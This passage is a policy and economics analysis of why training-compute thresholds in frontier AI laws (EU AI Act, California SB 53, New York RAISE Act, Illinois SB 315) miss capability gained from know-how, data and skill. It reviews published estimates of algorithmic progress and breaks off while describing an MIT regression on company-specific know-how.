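# Measuring the intangible part of frontier AI capability and what compute-based oversight misses

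## What compute-based oversight counts and what counts as intangible

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the large language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Since 2023 several governments have placed extra duties on the companies that develop them. Legislators worry that a model could cause large-scale harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks on its own, or escaping its developer's control. To decide which models a law covers, they have mostly used the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, called its *training compute*. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A *compute threshold* is a legal line, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which extra duties apply.

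Two companies can use the same amount of training compute and produce models of quite different ability, because one had better methods, better data or more experienced engineers. Economists call lasting assets of this sort *intangible capital*. A compute threshold misses more of a model's capability when these assets account for a larger share of it.

### How training compute adds up

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model works through text. The text comes in tokens, pieces of roughly a short word each. Engineers estimate the arithmetic of the whole process with a simple approximation:

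C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The formula ignores some smaller terms, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

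Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the European Union's threshold and a little over a third of the threshold American states use. If the developer doubles both the parameters and the text, training compute quadruples to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the American threshold too.

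Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. The model above would then need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 19,000 chips for ten weeks, and more in practice because real clusters never reach top speed. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse the two units. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI rules, mistakenly expands the unit in the legal thresholds as operations "per second".

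Scaling laws are the reason to treat this total as a sign of ability. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how a model's loss falls as training compute rises. Loss is the model's average error in predicting data, best measured on text that it did not see in training. Some loss remains however much a model is trained, but each tenfold increase in compute usually cuts the rest by about the same fraction (a power law), provided the developer increases parameters and data in a sensible ratio. Useful skills improve much less smoothly than loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that, during the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and the score then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no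 credit for a nearly correct answer. That may well be right, but in many dangerous tasks a nearly correct attempt also achieves nothing.

### Why legislators chose compute

Much of the appeal of compute-based oversight is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data. Developers have good reason to do so, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. EU law relies on this early estimate. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the AI Act's explanatory text, notes that training these models involves "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can know in advance that a model will reach the Act's compute threshold. A test of the finished model's abilities comes too late for any duty that should apply during training, such as guarding the model against theft.

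Outsiders can also check the compute figure afterwards. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so, as Heim and Koessler point out, it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Few other measures can be checked this way. For example, an evaluator needs access to the model to verify what it can do.

A high compute threshold automatically spares universities and most start-ups the burden of oversight, because training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assume a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and they leave out staff and all computing other than the main run. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a survey of how lawmakers have drafted such definitions, puts a 10^26 run at more than $100 million. On either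 figure, the exemption shrinks over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that pace holds, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost under $20 million in 2028.

Heim and Koessler's remaining argument is that compute is hard to game. A developer could stay under a benchmark-based limit by training the model to do badly on the benchmark, but cutting training compute makes the model weaker. This holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", because a better algorithm lets the developer cut compute and keep the ability. Heim and Koessler accept this, but class it as the natural progress of the field rather than evasion. That seems fair as a point about motive, but a regulator whose threshold misses a dangerous model has the same problem whatever the motive was.

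Even defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as only a proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and Heim and Koessler call the resulting proxy "very crude" because each of the three links is loose. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. The laws below mostly follow that advice. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than catching a harmless one, because the closer look will clear the harmless model but won't happen for the dangerous one.

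### The rules in force and the rules on the table

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers of models above that threshold to notify the government, report how they secured the model, and share the results of safety tests. No model on the market exceeded the threshold at the time. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to exceed it in February 2025. The article finds no strong technical basis for the figure. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the figure remained in use.

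The 10^26 threshold survived through California. The state's first attempt, SB 1047, also used it, but the version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 added a second test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this version also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model of 2024. The bill would therefore have covered a company that reached the same ability with less compute and more skill. Industry objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the legislature replaced the ability test with a minimum cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. No American state has since enacted anything like the May 2024 test.

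The table below follows the legal texts where they exist. For the EU, these are the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52*. For California, the table uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the enacted bill. For New York, it uses the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and for Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

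| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Compute threshold | Strictest duties fall on | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | 10^25, as a presumption of "systemic risk" that the provider can contest | Any provider of a model with systemic risk | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | Above 10^26 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A short report on each new model; safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers add a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
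| New York RAISE Act | Amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Much as California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 2028 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Much as California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also publish a yearly outside audit |
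| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US House | Introduced 23 July 2026, since revised; not law | 10^26 in the Great American AI Act, the draft it came from | Larger developers, in tiers | As introduced: model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |

The tenfold gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds represents about twenty months of growth, based on Heim and Koessler's estimate that training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. How the two systems use their thresholds matters more. The American statutes cover a model only if it crosses the threshold, whereas the European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The criteria the Commission must weigh include the quality of the training data. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable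 than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can change the threshold itself in response to better algorithms or hardware. European law therefore allows the Commission to take account of know-how and data if it chooses.

New York dropped such provisions within months of signing them into law. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or if its developer spent more than $5 million on compute to distill it from a larger frontier model, that is, to train it on the larger model's outputs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed this text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend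 it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced both the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also describes.

Deleting the cost floor means the law will reach more models as computing gets cheaper. Deleting the distillation clause narrows the law, which no longer reaches a small model that has picked up much of a large model's ability unless the small model itself passes 10^26. That clause was the only part of the original definition aimed at capability gained by means other than a large training run. The amendments also changed the test for a large developer from spending more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models to a test based on revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few customers would have been a large developer under the original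 test but no longer is.

Illinois then copied the common template and added the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. But the auditor is judging compliance with the Act, which does not cover how the company became good at building models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as one emerging state-level model, which seems right.

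The position in Congress is less settled. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on the subject for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The following month, Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill taken from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December there were three competing proposals, none of which has passed: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer,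 all three would let the government block dangerous models and none would override stronger state laws.

### What the reports contain

A regulator could in principle use compute only to decide which developers to question, and then ask them about everything else. The American statutes do little of this. Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue line publishes seven items about a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. None of these items concerns how the developer made the model. Large developers also publish a framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside testing, and the dangers of using a model inside the company before release. The topic closest to know-how is the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters).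 Training methods, which a rival could use to produce new weights, are not among the ten topics.

The EU asks for somewhat more. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation and a public summary of training content among the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, however much compute the model used. These give regulators at least a rough view of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks.

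In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and could call for new legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are nearly the same as the original reasons for choosing compute, which makes the review more likely to keep it.

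The laws also differ on which operations they count. California, New York and Illinois count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, the first large run, because later stages usually use only around 1% as much compute. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would.

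### Intangible capital and its three kinds

Intangible capital means lasting productive assets without physical form. A data centre and the chips inside it are tangible capital, while a training method that a company has spent two years perfecting is intangible. The company has already paid for the method, and it keeps improving each new model until a better method replaces it or competitors learn it. Unlike a chip, which can do only one job at a time, the same method can be applied to every run the company starts, and anyone else who obtains it can use it just as widely.

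*Algorithmic know-how* is knowledge of how to design and train models so that each operation achieves more. For example, in 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the formula above, the two took similar amounts of compute, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Once it published this finding, anyone could apply it without using more compute.

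*Data* covers the collections a developer has gathered, cleaned, bought or generated, and the choice of what to leave out. The formula C = 6 × parameters × tokens counts a token of spam the same as a token from a checked mathematical proof. Executive Order 14110 accounted for the difference in one case. It set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than for other models, because a fairly small model with the right data might be dangerous in that field. The state laws that inherited the 10^26 threshold left out the lower one.

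*Tacit and organisational skill* is the hardest to define. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully write down and that others learn mainly through practice and contact. Suppose the loss suddenly rises several weeks into a training run on tens of thousands of chips. An engineer who has seen this before may know whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change a setting, but may not be able to give a rule for the choice. Organisational skill belongs to the company more than to any one person. It includes how the company chooses among hundreds of research ideas and how quickly the people who run the chips hear from the people who design the model.

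Compute and intangibles overlap, because developers gain much of their know-how by using compute to run experiments that never become products. *R&D compute* is all the computing that goes into developing models: experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final training runs. The *final training run* produces the released model, and the thresholds count only the compute used in that run and in later modifications. If a company spends heavily on experiments and then trains a modest model very well, its success may come from compute that no threshold counts. Some proposals would address this with an entity-based trigger, a rule that applies to a company because of its size or research spending, regardless of how much compute any one model used. The $500 million revenue tests also consider a company's size, but they apply only to developers that have already crossed the 10^26 threshold.

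The open questions are how much of a frontier model's capability comes from know-how, data and skill that training compute leaves out, how to measure each of them, and how far compute thresholds and reporting rules go wrong by ignoring them. Researchers disagree about the size of this intangible share. The "Bitter Lesson", at one end of the debate, is the view that only methods that exploit more computing matter in the long run, so cleverness gives only a short-lived advantage. Heim and Koessler expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk, but gradually enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete.

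Some of this disagreement probably comes from comparing different models. Scale explains most of the difference between the best models and those of a few years earlier. Know-how explains more of the difference among models just behind the frontier, where several companies train with similar amounts of compute and get noticeably different results.

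## Measuring algorithmic progress as a saving in compute

Researchers usually measure know-how by the compute it saves. If a new training method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute, it has a *compute-equivalent gain* of three. This puts know-how in the same unit as the legal thresholds, so the two are easy to compare.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), such that the new method using C/f(C) operations matches the old method using C. If f(10^24) is 4, for example, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^23 operations to match an old-method run of 10^24. "Method" here covers everything about training except the amount of compute, including the design of the network, the rule that adjusts its parameters, and the balance between the number of parameters and the amount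 of training text. Earlier work mostly treated f as constant across scales, which is convenient but not guaranteed to be true. The gain may not even be finite, because the old method may stop improving at a level of performance that the new method can exceed.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of 2023 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms, but only the 10^25 FLOP counts towards a compute threshold. The concept works less well for distilled models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that a small model can match a large one with very little compute by learning from its outputs, but the developer can't use this method to surpass the large model.

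### Estimating the rate from past models

The cheapest way to estimate the gain is to collect data on existing models and look for a trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of test text. They started from a scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

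L = E + A / (q_N × N)^α + B / (q_D × D)^β

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated in the regression. The two q terms stand for how efficiently a method uses parameters and data. Nobody can observe them directly, so Ho and colleagues assumed that both grow exponentially with the calendar year and used the regression to estimate their growth rates. The fewer parameters and tokens later models need to reach a given loss, the faster the estimated q terms grow.

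They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. The total gain over eleven years was roughly 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, slightly below the 2.8-fold a year implied by an 8-month halving time. Most later writers round both rates to 3. The 90% interval is far wider than this difference, at about 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

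*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to productivity growth, which economists estimate as the part of economic growth that added capital and labour do not explain. Both are residuals, so they also include anything that the model used to estimate them omits or gets wrong. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore include gains from better training data, although people usually call the whole residual "algorithmic".

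An older approach avoids the scaling law by fixing one performance level and tracking the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that the result depends on the level chosen. Better methods seem to matter little at an easy level, which early models can reach with a little more compute, but they seem to account for almost all the progress at a hard level, which early models may never reach.

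Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the regression assumes all companies have equally good methods in any one year. Some companies are ahead, and each decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small trials. This can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods let a company use less data, extra data looks almost useless, so the regression attributes the improvement to the passage of time and overestimates progress.

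Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. The exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the regression. Because the rate of progress is the time trend divided by β, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, progress would fall from 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass and warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data.

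Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates but invented losses, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he let quality vary between companies, but more data of the same kind would not remove the bias. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 regression, concedes in Epoch AI's 2026 article that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

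### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher sets the method and the compute independently. Gundlach and colleagues worked with the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that almost all current language models use. It lets a model relate each token directly to the others in a passage. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design it displaced, reads tokens one at a time and carries a running memory forward.

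They took a very small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one component at a time with an older or rival version. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. No single component gained as much as twofold:

- Moving a step that rescales the numbers inside the network, so that it comes before each layer instead of after, gained 1.87-fold.
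- AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, gained 1.67-fold over a simpler rule.
- A newer way of encoding word order gained 1.44-fold.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input, gained 1.17-fold.
- The schedule for shrinking the size of each adjustment during training made a difference of less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, they found it was 7.9 times as efficient. The changes made after 2017 fell short by a similar proportion, with a combined gain of 1.33-fold against a predicted 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because the parts of a modern system suit one another, so putting one old part into it reduces efficiency more than the same part did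 in the older system.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found the same problem with a different design. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain and better data alone a 12-fold gain. Multiplying these would give 44-fold, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold. Combining the savings claimed in separate papers will therefore usually overstate total progress.

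The small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues did not explain the 22,000-fold gain that the regression had found. They measured a 7.9-fold gain, and multiplying it by generous estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test raised the total to only about 76-fold.

### Why two changes make up most of the gain

Most of the missing progress may come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They then fitted a power law to the part of the loss that training can remove. That part fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute.

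The small difference in exponents makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow with compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, since 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28. Every hundredfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 3.6. The fitted gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. By contrast, the post-2017 changes to the Transformer barely altered the exponent.

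The other method that depends on scale is the rebalancing behind Chinchilla, which increases parameters and training text at the same rate. In a 2020 OpenAI paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most additional compute for a larger model and comparatively little for more text. The imbalance under that advice grows with the compute budget, so correcting it saves more on a large run than on a moderate one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, not from an experiment, and they note that nobody knows how many developers followed the old advice.

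They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and reached a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
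| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares have to be calculated from logarithms because gains multiply, whereas their logarithms add. In base-10 logarithms, the 352-fold and 3.7-fold gains account for (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53, or 88%, of the total 3,360-fold gain. Dividing their combined gain of about 1,300-fold by 3,360 would give the two changes only 39%. The same method would give the remaining 2.6-fold gain less than 0.1%, so the shares would not add up to 100%.

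The 2.6-fold gain from "everything else" is mostly an estimate from other studies. It combines a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with about 1.3-fold from all the other changes tested. Over eleven years, it averages about 9% a year. The full 3,360-fold gain averages 2.1-fold a year and is smaller than the regression's total by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or an error in the extrapolation could each explain the gap.

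The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula, and the 2023 figure lies nearly five orders of magnitude beyond that. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would fall to 485-fold or rise to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and an expertly tuned LSTM might scale better. Gundlach and colleagues have revised the totals since their first version, so later works quote several different ones. The finding that two changes dominate held in both the revision and the sensitivity tests, so it deserves more confidence than any particular total.

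### What scale dependence implies

If this account is right, much algorithmic know-how helps only developers who already have a lot of compute. A company at the frontier in 2023 could get a thousands-fold gain from the previous decade's published methods. A developer training with 10^16 FLOP got perhaps a 20-fold gain from the same methods, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law over ten years. This is mildly reassuring for a regulator, because the developers who benefit most from such methods are also the most likely to cross a compute threshold.

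Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates how much of the past trend in algorithmic efficiency depended on growing compute budgets. With figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time for efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. The article also argues that Gundlach and colleagues probably understate scale dependence, because they give mixture-of-experts designs a fixed twofold gain. One other study puts that gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and another puts it at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

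Not every improvement behaves like this. Strict filtering of training text, for instance, seems to help small runs more than large ones. The evidence comes almost entirely from pre-training, and nobody has measured a gain function for the reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the success.

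Scale dependence also undermines the idea of a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same method but are each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage widens as compute increases. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays twofold, so its growth rate is 0%. A researcher who used the LSTM as the reference would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the method did not change after the first model.

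*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes this point to its extreme in a model where better algorithms raise capability only as long as training compute stays ahead of them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. The paper also suggests a reason not to rely on this result, which is that researchers at large companies have looked for methods that work in large runs because they had the compute for them. If a law or a shortage limited compute, they would look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The slow progress measured at small scale may therefore partly reflect researchers' focus on large runs.

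### Newer estimates, from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

Studies of recent models tend to give higher rates. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so few cover both old and new models. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty.

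They then assumed that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that the models in each family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for every model, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

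Almost all the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only four models per family. The estimate is 5-fold a year from the original Llama family, 4-fold from Llama 2, and 20-fold from Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the outlier and had no good reason to drop it, so their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. If they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate is 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. They also assume that the saving is the same at every scale, but they say that this may be wrong and that they lack the data to test it.

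The highest estimates measure *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits lines through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each level of capability. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction in compute a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Scher expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's 2026 article gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold saving every month would give a yearly rate of 5^12, or about 244 million.

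| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss after pre-training, by regression | 2012–2023 | 2.5 to 2.8 (1.5–64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss after pre-training, extrapolated along the growth of compute | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, "everything else" only | The same, without the two scale-dependent changes | 2012–2023 | 1.09 |
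| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP, recipes and data together | 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks, most capable models | To 2025 | 6 (1–50) |
| MIRI | Catch-up with capabilities already reached | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training | Current | 10 (2–50) |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates, half the weight on running costs | Mixed | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) |

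The last row comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli needed the rate for a model of AI systems doing AI research. Because that model depends on how many copies of a system a given stock of chips can run, he gave half the weight to how fast the compute needed to use models is falling. He gave the other half to three estimates for training, including the 9% a year implied by Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent improvements. His 2.5-fold figure almost equals the one from the 2024 regression, but this is a coincidence. He also found that uncertainty about his rate affected his conclusions more than all his other inputs combined.

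The low rates in the table come from controlled experiments on small models, mostly with older methods. The high ones come from recent commercial models, where reasoning training, synthetic data and learning from other models' outputs all count as savings. The bias Whitfill identified and training aimed at the benchmarks may both inflate the observational estimates. Patel and Han give several reasons why their own figure is probably too low for the frontier. They argue that much of the work on model design in those years made very large runs possible, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. Anson Ho calls the evidence as a whole "pretty shoddy", and his guess of 10-fold a year is more a judgement about all of it than a measurement.

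### Choosing a rate

Suppose a regulator wants to know when a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 will take less than the European threshold of 10^25. The wait in years is log(10) divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. The wait varies widely across the rates in the table: about five years at 1.57-fold a year, two and a half years at 2.5-fold, fifteen months at 6-fold and nine months at 20-fold.

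A catch-up rate is the right kind for this question because the regulator cares about what a model can do, not whether its developer invented anything. The rate should include every stage of training and the benefit of copying larger models. Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 probably reflects the uncertainty best, and it gives a wait of between seven months and a little over three years. A regulator who plans for the middle of that range will miss models that ought to be covered if progress is faster.

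A hard limit on everyone's training compute calls for assuming a lower rate of algorithmic progress than a threshold does. Smaller developers would have no larger models to learn from, as they do under a threshold, and compute would not grow to bring out the gains that depend on scale. Forethought concludes that such a limit would hold for longer than its supporters expect when they assume a threefold saving every year. The experimental figures of about 1.1-fold to 1.6-fold a year are the natural starting point, but they need a generous margin added because developers under a limit would work much harder on small runs than anyone has so far.

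Effective compute is the relevant measure of the frontier's overall growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that it grows about 10-fold a year. That figure already includes cheaper hardware and rising investment, which together multiply physical compute about fourfold, leaving only about 2.5-fold for algorithms. Epoch AI's 10-fold figure is for software alone, so the two estimates do not confirm each other, and multiplying the first by the growth in physical compute would count that growth twice. Over a longer period, hardware can account for an even larger share of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain to methods shared across the industry, compared with growth of nearly 5,000-fold in compute at the frontier.

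Official documents often give a rate without the details needed to choose between these uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a single 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), which warns that efficiency gains could eventually make compute-based governance infeasible, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold. The lower end comes from the 2024 regression and the upper end from Scher's catch-up analysis, so the range mixes two quantities as well as two levels of uncertainty. Anyone who relies on a yearly rate should know which older method it is measured against, at what scale of compute, and whether it covers data and post-training. The rate is also an average across companies, some of which are well ahead of it.

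## Separating a company's own know-how from its scale

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress describes the whole industry. To see what one company knows that others don't, researchers have to compare models from many companies while allowing for each model's compute and release date. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT do this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the source of the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods mentioned above. They compare 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, measuring performance by MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects.

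### Splitting a score into four parts

Mertens and colleagues fit one equation to all the models:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

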